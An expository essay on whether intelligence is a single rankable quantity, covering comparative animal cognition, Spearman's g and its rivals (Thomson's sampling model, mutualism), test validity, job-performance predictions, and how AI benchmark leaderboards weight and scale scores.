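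In a commentary on Kelly's essay in The New Atlantis, Alan Jacobs compares dogs, crows and chimpanzees. Dogs respond to human voices, faces and gestures in ways that chimpanzees can't, but can't use tools as crows do. Jacobs concludes that it isn't meaningful to ask which of the three is most intelligent.

Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on a Princeton blog, points out that playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's writer at all of them, and so is a better centre fielder however the skills are weighted. A reader replied that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. That limits how often the comparison applies. Where one animal remembers better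 and another uses tools better, as with Kelly's squirrels and people, neither ranks higher until someone decides how to weight those abilities.

### What happens when researchers compare animals

Whether animals show a consistent order of intelligence is partly an empirical question. The psychologist Euan Macphail gave the boldest answer in the 1980s, proposing that non-human vertebrates are equal in intelligence, both in the kinds of things they can learn and in how well they learn them. He exempted humans because of language. His proposal was a null hypothesis, a claim to hold until someone refutes it, and it is difficult to refute. If a goldfish fails a test that a monkey passes, the goldfish may be less intelligent, or it may have seen the symbols poorly, wanted the reward less, or been unable to make the required movement. Psychologists call these other factors contextual variables.

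Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, reviewed the evidence and agreed with half of Macphail's hypothesis. They found no differences in kind among non-human vertebrates, and attributed apparent differences to contextual variables that experimenters had overlooked. But they think species do differ in degree, mainly in how carefully an experimenter must adjust the context before the animal succeeds. An animal that can learn in almost any set-up is more flexible than one that needs a carefully arranged one, so species can still be ranked in a sense. The weakness of this approach is that a defender of Macphail can always blame a failure on some variable that nobody has tried yet.

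The strongest evidence for an order comes from primates. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, collected published experiments in nine areas, including tool use, detour problems and learning to reverse a habit. To limit the effect of contextual variables, they compared only animals with similar backgrounds in studies with very similar procedures. They then fitted a statistical model to test whether some genera do better on all kinds of problem or each excels at particular kinds.

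Genera differed in overall performance, but Deaner and colleagues found none that did especially well in particular areas. Great apes outperformed other primates as a group, although not every ape genus ranked above every monkey genus. *Apes are smarter than monkeys* (Dienekes, 2006) lists the top five genera as orangutans, chimpanzees and bonobos, spider monkeys, gorillas, and *Presbytis*, a genus of leaf-eating monkeys.

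This finding is a problem for Kelly, who saw no evidence of any order among animals, and for Macphail. But it covers only primates, whose similar hands, eyes and diets let them take the same tests fairly easily. The failure to find specialists also doesn't prove that there are none, because many genera took part in only some of the experiments, which makes a particular talent hard to detect.

MacLean and colleagues (2014) made a much wider comparison, testing 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it. Searching in the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder to get food, and then faced a transparent one. Reaching straight for the food and bumping into the cylinder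 counted as an error. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted success better than anything else the researchers examined, while the size of a species' social groups predicted little.

A 2025 reanalysis of the task with the moved food, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, found that only the monkeys and apes scored reliably above chance, which was one in three because the animals chose among three cups. The reanalysis included just three bird averages, though, too few to say much about birds. MacLean and colleagues had themselves found that brain size predicted the inhibition scores of monkeys and apes but not of other mammals.

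*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds matched apes on the cylinder task despite their far smaller brains. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* then found that parrots did much worse than the crows and ravens. This was odd because parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, so the fault may lie with the task. MacLean and colleagues' results show that species differ in how they handle a transparent cylinder, but they are much weaker evidence that species differ in general self-control, and weaker still as a ranking of intelligence.

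All these studies compare species. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) examines whether, within a species, individuals that do well on one task also do well on others. It combined 555 correlations between pairs of tasks and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. The interval excludes zero, so animals that do well on one task do tend to do slightly better on others. But performance on one task typically accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in performance on another (0.185 squared is about 0.034).

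Other researchers report figures that sound more impressive. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, cite positive correlations across tasks in mice and several kinds of birds. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* gives a range of 30 to 60 per cent for the variation that a single factor explains in animal studies. These figures are less at odds with Poirier and colleagues' average than they seem. One common method looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If there are *k* tasks and every pair correlates at *r*, that sum captures this share:

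(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With six tasks and a correlation of 0.185, the factor's share of the variation is (1 + 5 × 0.185) / 6, or about 32 per cent. With no correlation, it would still be one sixth, or about 17 per cent. So a factor that "explains 30 per cent" of the variation can come from tasks whose scores are only weakly correlated.

The result also depends on which tasks go into the battery. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* tested 31 birds on nine tasks and analysed all 84 ways of choosing six of them. Only 14 sets produced a significant single factor, and only one set met the general assumptions of the method. This shows how easily a researcher could find or miss a general factor by picking a different six tasks, though the sample is too small to prove that no general factor exists.

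Poirier and colleagues' weak correlations don't contradict Deaner and colleagues' ranking of primates. Differences among individual pigeons might have little to do with any general ability, even if pigeons as a whole differ from chimpanzees in that ability. Ranking species therefore requires different evidence from ranking individuals within a species.

### Tests that suit animals like us

People designed all of these tasks, and many favour animals that resemble people. Reaching around a cylinder is a natural movement for a monkey, but a bird has to use its beak and a dolphin couldn't attempt it. Researchers often use visual puzzles with objects on a tray, which suit primates better than animals that rely on smell. A set of tests based on remembering thousands of hiding places would rank squirrels above humans. Desmond and Haslam say other species have to play on a field humans laid out,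 by rules at which humans already excel.

An unfair choice of tasks doesn't make the results false. The bias enters when someone treats the cylinder task as a fair sample of everything minds can do. Researchers can reduce it by adding tasks at which other animals excel and by adapting each task to the animal's body and senses. They can't remove it entirely, because no one has a neutral list of all possible tasks to sample from.

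Definitions of machine intelligence involve similar choices, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that these choices express values. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is also a thick concept, because calling someone healthy describes her body and approves of its condition. Similarly, calling a machine intelligent partly means that what it does is worth doing.

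Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such values in several definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid work such as looking after one's own children. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test" requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, whereas *Levels of AGI*, a framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, excludes physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept such values but object when people present these choices as purely technical, because that shuts everyone else out of deciding which machines are worth building.

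One reply is that a definition can reflect people's values and still yield measurements that are true or false, just as people invented the rules of baseball but a fan can still get the score wrong. A machine either turns $100,000 into $1 million in the time allowed or it doesn't, even if we think making money is a poor test of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept part of this. They describe a "deflationary" approach in which people adopt a standard to compare systems consistently, without claiming that it is the only real or objective one. But they add that in practice, people who start this way end up bringing in their own values. Morris and colleagues, for instance, first seek a common language for comparing models, but then argue that the tasks should reflect what people value beyond money.

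The reply works only if the definition settles what counts as success before anyone measures it. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can "acceptably" perform. Two assessors could watch the same machine teach the same class and disagree about whether it taught acceptably. They would have to agree on a standard of teaching before either could be wrong about the fraction.

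## Does the general factor in human test scores show that intelligence is a real quantity?

Someone who scores above average on one mental test will probably score above average on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. This tendency is much stronger in people than the faint one researchers have found within animal species, and it is the best evidence that realists about intelligence have. A single ability behind all the tests would explain it, but other things could too.

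### What Spearman found in two schools

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904. He tested children at a village school and boys at a preparatory school on how finely they could tell two musical tones apart, and gave the village children similar tests with lights and weights. He compared the results with several rankings of the children, because he didn't want to decide in advance what intelligence was. Some rankings came from exams and some from teachers' impressions. For "common sense", he asked the oldest child in the village group to rank the others by how sharp they were outside school.

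At the preparatory school, every ability correlated positively with every other:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Oddly, the boys' musical talent correlated more strongly with their performance in Latin and Greek than with their ability to tell tones apart. The figures for pitch come from only the 22 boys who took music lessons.

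Spearman concluded that dissimilar abilities correlate because they all draw on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one underlying ability, and he said the nature of the function was outside his paper's scope.

He was bolder about the senses. In the village, the intelligence rankings correlated with the sensory rankings at only 0.38 on average. Spearman pointed out that errors of measurement lower a correlation, and he corrected for this by using how well different measures of the same thing agreed. The intelligence rankings correlated with one another at 0.55 and the sensory rankings at 0.25, which gives

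0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.02

No true correlation can exceed 1, so some of this figure must be error. A second method gave 1.04 or 0.96, depending on how many of the rankings Spearman combined. He took the average, which is almost exactly 1, and concluded that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination coincide completely. That was too much to infer from such data, because the corrected figure would have been 0.87 if the sensory rankings had correlated with one another at 0.35 instead of 0.25.

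### How to extract a general factor from four tests

On Spearman's theory, a person's score on a test depends on a general ability, g, which every test draws on, and on something specific to that test. With all scores on a common scale, this is

score on test i = λᵢ × g + a part specific to test i

The test's loading, λᵢ, is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

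Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, puzzles 0.6 and memory 0.5. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the full set is:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | | |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A psychologist sees only the six correlations and has to work back to the loadings. She can find the square of the vocabulary loading by multiplying the correlations of vocabulary with arithmetic and with puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles:

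(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8. Factor analysis does this for many tests at once by finding the loadings that most closely reproduce all the correlations.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in that test that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent. Their average, 43.5 per cent, is within the range of 40 to 60 per cent that *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives as usual for intelligence tests. The weighted-sum method that many animal researchers use would give about 57 per cent for the same four tests, because the sum also includes some of the variation specific to each test.

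Spearman's theory also makes a prediction that can fail. There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs, and if g is all they share, multiplying the two correlations gives the same answer each time:

0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

For Spearman's four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close. But Cyril Burt, working with more data, found that some tests were more strongly correlated than g alone could explain. Spearman reluctantly accepted "group factors", which only some tests share. Psychologists now usually describe abilities as a hierarchy, with specific tests at the bottom, broader abilities such as verbal or spatial ability above them, and g at the top. The hierarchy fits the data better, but partly because it is more flexible, so its fit is weaker evidence for g than a good fit from Spearman's original theory would have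 been.

### Thomson's 10,000 processes

Godfrey Thomson, another early psychologist, showed that tests can correlate in this way without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes and that each test uses a sample of them.

Suppose there are 10,000 such processes. People differ in how strong each one is, and someone's strength in one says nothing about her strength in the rest. A vocabulary test draws on 6,400 of them at random, arithmetic on 4,900, puzzles on 3,600 and memory on 2,500. A person's score on a test is the total strength of the processes it uses. Since the vocabulary test uses 64 per cent of all processes, it should share about 64 per cent of the 4,900 that arithmetic uses, or 3,136. If all processes vary equally, the correlation is the number shared, divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

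3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

This correlation is the same as before, and so are the other five. Puzzles and memory, for example, share 900 processes, and 900 / √(3,600 × 2,500) = 0.30. A psychologist with only the table of correlations couldn't tell whether they came from one general ability or 10,000 unrelated processes.

In this model, the total strength of all 10,000 processes plays the statistical role of g. Vocabulary scores correlate with that total at exactly 0.8. But the total doesn't cause anyone's vocabulary score. If someone gets better at one of the 3,600 processes that the vocabulary test doesn't use, her total rises but her vocabulary score stays the same.

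### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, which they adapted from equations for species that benefit one another. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) restates the theory that each ability grows towards its own limit, which depends on a person's genes and environment, and that growth in one ability also helps others grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean.

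If xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ its growth rate and Kᵢ its own limit, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, then

rate of growth of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

So each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever help it gets from the rest.

Suppose each point of vocabulary adds 0.2 points to reasoning, and each point of reasoning adds 0.2 points to vocabulary. One child has a limit of 100 for each skill without this help and reaches 125 in both with it, because 100 + 0.2 × 125 = 125. A second child has the same limit for reasoning but a limit of 124 for vocabulary. She reaches 150 in vocabulary and 130 in reasoning. She reasons better than the first child only because her larger vocabulary helped.

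Across many children, this makes the two abilities correlate even if their limits are unrelated. If the limits vary equally, the correlation is 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2²), or about 0.38. With four abilities that all help one another at the same strength, it rises to 0.67. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a model in which all abilities help one another equally produces exactly the same pattern of variation as a model with one general factor and equal loadings. They add that the scores will correlate positively even if the effects are weak and some are negative.

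### What would tell the explanations apart?

Since the correlations can be identical, psychologists need other evidence. The obvious experiment is to train one ability and see whether the others change.

If g causes the correlations and vocabulary training affects only what is specific to vocabulary, a child who learns more words should get no better at arithmetic. If something raised g, all her scores should rise, and vocabulary should rise more than memory because it has a higher loading on g.

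On Thomson's model, the benefits of training should spread wherever tests share processes. In the example, the memory test shares 1,600 of its 2,500 processes with the vocabulary test, so training that strengthened all 2,500 equally would add 64 points to the vocabulary score for every 100 it added to the memory score. On the mutualism model, the benefits should also spread, but more slowly. Raising a child's vocabulary limit from 100 to 124 would eventually add 25 points to her vocabulary but only 5 to her reasoning.

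According to van der Maas and colleagues, training one ability often has only weak effects on others, and mostly on closely related ones. That is some evidence against a version of Thomson's model in which tests overlap heavily and training strengthens the shared processes. But practice at a memory test might teach only tricks for that test and leave the shared processes unchanged. Weak transfer doesn't refute mutualism either, because mutualism requires only weak effects between abilities. An experiment to distinguish mutualism from g would have to detect a small benefit that might take years to appear.

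Some researchers have instead followed people as they grow up. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started out reasoning better improved more at vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a g model or "investment theory", on which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. This is some of the best evidence for mutualism, but the study was observational. Good schools or friends who read a lot might have given some participants both a head start in vocabulary and faster progress in reasoning. The study also covers only two abilities, and starts at an age when much of their growth is over.

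Van der Maas and colleagues also compared models on data from the WAIS-III, a widely used intelligence test for adults. A network of directly linked abilities fitted the data better than a hierarchy with g at the top. But the researchers had used the same data to remove links that weren't statistically significant, which gave the network an advantage.

Jensen and Eysenck, both defenders of g, made several objections to Thomson's model. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tests seem to overlap a lot. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the others. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are robust. The brain damage finding is also a problem for the view that g is one mechanism behind every test,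 though defenders of that view can reply that the damage affected only a specific ability.

Gignac objected to mutualism on the grounds that g is stable from about age three. If abilities become correlated because improvement in one improves the others, the correlations should be lower in small children, who have had less time for this to happen. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

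More than one explanation could be right. Van der Maas and colleagues think it is almost impossible to write a test that uses only one ability, so some of the overlap that Thomson described is inevitable. They also find it implausible that abilities never help one another develop. Their model includes both effects and gives some abilities, such as working memory, more influence than others. Working memory could then correlate almost perfectly with g without being a general intelligence.

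### Differences between people and mechanisms inside them

Even if a single factor explained all the correlations, it wouldn't follow that a corresponding mechanism exists in anyone's head. Factor analysis explains why people's scores differ, not how anyone solves a problem. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of chess. Differences in practice may explain why some people play better than others, but they explain very little about how a player chooses a move.

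A general factor can arise even when no single part of the thing being measured produces it. Expensive houses tend to have larger kitchens, more bathrooms and better insulation than cheap ones, so a factor analysis of houses would probably find a general factor. That factor has a real cause, but the cause is the buyer's budget rather than any part of the house. The same could be true of test scores if, say, good schooling improved many separate abilities at once.

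A mechanism can also exist without producing a factor. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, people could still reason and remember as well as they do now, but there would be no differences for g to explain. Factor analysis would then find no general factor, even if everyone reasoned with a single all-purpose mechanism.

*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* argues that the theory of general intelligence confuses a factor that describes differences among people with something that operates within each person. Such a mechanism could still exist, but showing that it does requires evidence from within individuals, such as how their brains work or what happens to a person's other abilities when one changes.

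### Is g a cause, a summary or a mistake?

Arthur Jensen was probably the best-known modern defender of g as a real cause. He described it as a biologically based variable, and others who share his view point out that g scores are partly heritable and correlate with brain size. Van der Maas and colleagues complain that Jensen never really explains what g is. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes an ongoing debate in which psychologists have identified g with mental energy and with mental speed.

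Biological evidence can't settle the matter by itself. Physical health also depends partly on genes and correlates with many features of the body, but no single organ produces it. On the mutualism model, a person's genes help set the limits of her separate abilities, so her overall score would be partly heritable even if no general ability existed.

Jensen's side can reply that people often know a cause exists before they know what it is, as they did with temperature. If ten cheap thermometers all rise and fall together, we can reasonably believe that something is affecting them all. But we can also light a fire and watch all ten thermometers rise, and psychologists don't yet agree on anything that raises g in a similar way.

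Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, made the most famous attack on g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that factor analysis gives a mathematical summary of a table of correlations, and that psychologists had mistaken this summary for an object in the head, an error he called reification. He also relied on Louis Thurstone, who had analysed test scores into several separate abilities and no general one. If two equally good analyses of the same scores disagree about whether g exists, the scores alone can't show that it does.

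Gould was right that extracting a factor doesn't prove that there is anything behind it, as Thomson's 10,000 processes show. But the statistics can't disprove g either, because a general ability would produce exactly the same table as Thomson's processes. Thurstone's separate abilities are also less of a problem for g than Gould suggested, because Thurstone eventually allowed them to correlate, and psychologists can extract a general factor from correlated abilities. Whatever g is, psychologists didn't create the positive correlations by doing factor analysis. They could have found instead that people who are good with words are usually bad with numbers.

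A third option is to define intelligence by the tests. Boring did this in 1923, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, when he wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." People often quote the sentence to make fun of intelligence research. Boring adopted the definition, and repeated it at the end of his article, but he meant it as a starting point that psychologists would extend as they learned what test scores correlate with. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* goes too far when it objects that the sentence wasn't Boring's opinion, only what someone who didn't know the research would think. He already thought that the tests measured a common factor, which he compared to the power that drives different machines. He also warned against treating the score as a measure of someone's whole mind. People were alarmed at the time that the average American had a "mental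 age" of fourteen. Boring replied that this meant only that the capacity the tests measure stops growing at about that age, while people's knowledge and skills presumably go on growing throughout adult life.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom defended Boring's sentence in 2014, and meant it literally. They argued that if mutualism is true, an IQ score is an index, like the Dow Jones average of share prices. The Dow Jones summarises how some companies are doing but doesn't make any of them profitable, and it has no true value apart from the companies its publishers choose to include. Similarly, people who chose different tests would be defining a different index, not measuring the same intelligence more or less accurately. They could choose tests that predict success at school or work well, or tests of the abilities a society values. They could even count the books someone owns, if owning books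 helps abilities to grow.

*Life Beyond “General Intelligence”* reaches a similar conclusion using process-overlap theory, a modern relative of Thomson's model, and treats IQ as an index of specific abilities. *More than just 1 g* proposes a compromise with two general factors. One is a summary of its parts and relates most to acquired knowledge, while the other is a common cause and relates most to reasoning about new problems.

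A natural objection to the index view is that different IQ tests rank people in much the same order. Boring noticed that whole intelligence tests correlate with each other more highly than the separate parts of a test do, and it is tempting to infer that they all measure the same thing. But this follows from the correlations, whatever causes them. If every pair of tests correlates at r, then two batteries of k different tests correlate at

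kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If each battery has ten tests and the tests correlate at 0.42, the average in the four-test example, the batteries correlate at about 0.88. This would be just as true if Thomson were right, but it does mean that the choice of tests usually matters less than the comparison with share prices suggests, at least when both batteries contain a wide variety of tests.

### Can a test be valid if there is nothing to measure?

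Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, since a room has a temperature and a hotter room pushes the mercury higher. They thought psychologists had put too much emphasis on what scores correlate with. Cronbach and Meehl's method, for instance, judges an anxiety test by whether its scores fit a whole pattern of evidence.

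On this standard, the tests are a valid measure of g only if g exists and causes the scores. If mutualism is right, there is no g to measure. If Thomson is right, the total of all the processes exists but doesn't cause the scores. A test might still be a valid measure of something narrower, such as working memory. So Borsboom didn't contradict himself by setting a realist standard for validity in 2004 and defending the index view ten years later. He thought that measuring intelligence requires a real attribute, and came to think that IQ tests might not have one to measure.

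The standard is hard to apply, because a psychologist can't know whether a test is valid until she knows what causes the scores, and the defenders of the different models disagree about that. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, explains that the answer also depends on what "measures" means, which differs between the main theories of measurement. Someone who treats IQ as an index can say that the test measures the index perfectly well, but she can then object only that IQ is a poor index for the job, not that the test measures intelligence badly.

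### What the scores predict

Scores on g predict school results, job performance, income, health and lifespan. Psychologists have argued most recently about job performance, because the standard estimate of how well g predicts it may be much too high.

That figure came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, who put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. The correlation in the underlying studies was only 0.28. Hunter had raised it to 0.36 to allow for errors in supervisors' ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. He then raised it to 0.51 to allow for restriction of range. Researchers can measure job performance only among people who got the job. If employers hire only high scorers, the workers' scores are bunched together, which makes the correlation lower than it would be among all applicants.

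Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that the second correction was a mistake. In most of the studies, researchers had tested people who already had jobs, and in the rest the employers never saw the scores, so the test results had not affected who was hired. The workers' scores would be less spread out than applicants' scores only if employers had used some other hiring method that happened to favour high scorers. Hunter had assumed that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as workers' scores. Sackett and colleagues calculated that this would require the hiring method to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more. The highest such correlation they could find was about 0.50, which would shrink the spread by no more than a tenth unless employers hired fewer than about one applicant in ten.

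They therefore dropped the second correction, added other studies and found an average of 0.31, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews. In *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from SIOP, the American society for industrial and organizational psychologists, Sackett calls this the most important paper of his career.

A correlation of 0.51 would mean that test scores account for about 26 per cent of the variation in job performance, while 0.31 would mean about 10 per cent. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 67 per cent of people with above-average scores would also be above-average workers under the old correlation. Under the new one, about 60 per cent would be, compared with 50 per cent if scores were unrelated to performance.

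Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the new figures to hiring in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, and critics replied. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends correcting for restriction of range in studies of existing workers and denies that cognitive tests predict much less than psychologists had thought. Other critics object that the new estimate ignores job complexity. The old figure of 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, whereas Sackett and colleagues included all jobs because the estimates for interviews and other methods also cover all jobs.

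The critics are probably right that there is some restriction of range, as Sackett and colleagues accept, but increasing 0.31 by a tenth gives only 0.34. To justify a figure near 0.51, the critics would have to show that employers' other hiring methods pick out high scorers far more effectively than the evidence suggests, or that the studies of simpler jobs should be excluded.

These figures don't show what g is, or whether a ranking needs to do more than predict. The scores could predict job performance because g is a general ability that helps people in many jobs, or because it is an index of separate abilities that do. Most of the studies also measured performance by asking supervisors, so the outcome that the scores predict is itself largely a matter of judgement.

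## Can results on many tasks be combined into one ranking?

An IQ score combines results on many short tests, and most AI leaderboards similarly combine results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. Even someone sure that a general ability lies behind the results has to decide how to combine them. That decision affects some comparisons in the final ranking but not others.

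### Which comparisons depend on the weights?

Suppose three systems take three tasks and get these percentage scores:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 65 | 61.7 | 61.25 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 45 | 43.3 | 45.0 |

A and B both do better than C on every task, so each dominates C. A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. C comes last with any positive weights, just as the blogger was a worse centre fielder than any major-league player no matter how anyone weighted the skills.

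The order of A and B is another matter. A's lead over B is

30w₁ − 20w₂ − 15w₃

where the w's are the weights and add up to 1. With equal weights, B leads by 1.7 points. If the first task counts for half, A leads by 6.25. If the other two tasks have equal weight, the lead changes hands when the first task's weight passes about 37 per cent. Without weights, the results give only a partial order, in which A and B both rank above C but neither ranks above the other.

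C's last place still depends on which tasks the tester chose. If she added a fourth task at which C did best, none of the others would dominate C. Publishers of AI indexes do change their tasks between versions. Researchers who try to avoid choosing tasks by averaging over all possible environments must still decide how to weight the environments.

Even equal weights depend on how the tester divides the tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, notes that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in the model, even though the questions stayed the same. If the tester splits task 1 this way and weights the resulting four tasks equally, A overtakes B, as the last column of the table shows.

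The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for openly available models, had a similar problem. Sha and Zhao (2026) found in *BenchScope* that two of its six benchmarks ranked 4,576 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Giving all six equal weight therefore counted twice whatever those two measure. When they tried 10,000 random weightings, the leader changed in 38 per cent of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. The share was only 12 per cent when the weights stayed close to equal, and 63 per cent when they varied wildly. With thousands of models, many of them closely related, first place can depend on a tiny difference in score. But the model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics, so its overall rank was a poor guide for anyone who wanted a model to do maths.

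Smaller comparisons of newer models have produced steadier rankings. *StoreBench* (2026) tests AI agents at running an online shop and scores them on business results, reliability and continuity. Under three different weightings, the top four models and the last one kept their places, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were close together in the middle, swapped. This was a weak test of the ranking's stability, because business results counted for at least half of the score each time. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far models change their tone when a prompt asks them to. The top four models were the same under every scoring rule its developers tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights.

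*AI Cartography* (2026) found a similar pattern after correcting a large leaderboard for noise instead of changing its weights. About 90 per cent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1 per cent. Leaderboards seem to be much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at identifying the best model, even though the top-ranked model gets most of the attention.

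Sometimes no weighting can represent two tasks well. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores correlate at ρ, the best that a positively weighted average can do is to correlate with both of them at

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Equal weights achieve this. The sum of the two scores has a covariance of 1 + ρ with each score and a standard deviation of √(2 + 2ρ), and dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the formula. For the two near-duplicates, the limit is 0.99. In a set of 188 mostly well-known models, scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlated at −0.64, which gives a limit of about 0.42. Across all 4,576 models, the same two benchmarks correlated at about +0.5, and the limit was about 0.87. So how well one number can sum up two abilities depends partly on the systems being compared.

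### Why averaging needs more than an order

Besides weighting the tasks, a tester has to choose a scale for the scores. Suppose system D scores 50 and 99 per cent on two tasks, and system E scores 74 and 78. E has the higher average. The tester could instead convert each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 99 per cent means 99 right answers for each wrong one, so its log-odds are about 4.60.

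| System | Scores | Average score | Log-odds | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50, 99 | 74.5 | 0, 4.60 | 2.30 |
| E | 74, 78 | 76.0 | 1.05, 1.27 | 1.16 |

D now leads. Log-odds are a sensible scale if mistakes matter. A system that improves from 98 to 99 per cent halves its errors, whereas one that improves from 50 to 51 per cent removes only one error in fifty. In percentages the two improvements are equal, but in log-odds the first is about 18 times as large. Converting the scores changes only how much each lead counts, not who did better on either task.

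Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning, as with first, second and third in a race, so any conversion that preserves the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so people can change only the zero point and the size of the unit, by replacing x with ax + b, where a is positive.

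Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale. The average of 10°C and 20°C is 15°C, or 59°F. Converting first gives 50°F and 68°F, which also average 59°F. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) contrasts this with the severity of earthquakes. If the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale for severity were arbitrary, an average of experts' estimates would be meaningful only relative to the scale they chose. The median requires only that the order be meaningful, because the middle item stays in the middle under any conversion that preserves order.

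Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use Stevens's scheme to decide which statistics are allowed ignore decades of criticism and of progress in data analysis. The scheme can be too strict for test scores. The average of D's two percentages has a clear meaning whether or not percentages form an interval scale of ability. It is the chance that D answers correctly if someone picks one of the two tasks at random and then a random question from it. E is better by that standard. But concluding that E has more ability requires assuming that going from 50% to 51% takes as much additional ability as going from 98% to 99%, and the percentages give no reason to think so.

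The difference matters when one AI system grades another's work. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares the marks that AI judges and human workers gave to the same answers on a nine-point scale. It shows that a judge can put all the answers to each question in the right order and still get the averages wrong. Even a judge whose marks were only 0.12 points too high on average differed from the workers by 17.3 percentage points in the share of answers it rated acceptable.

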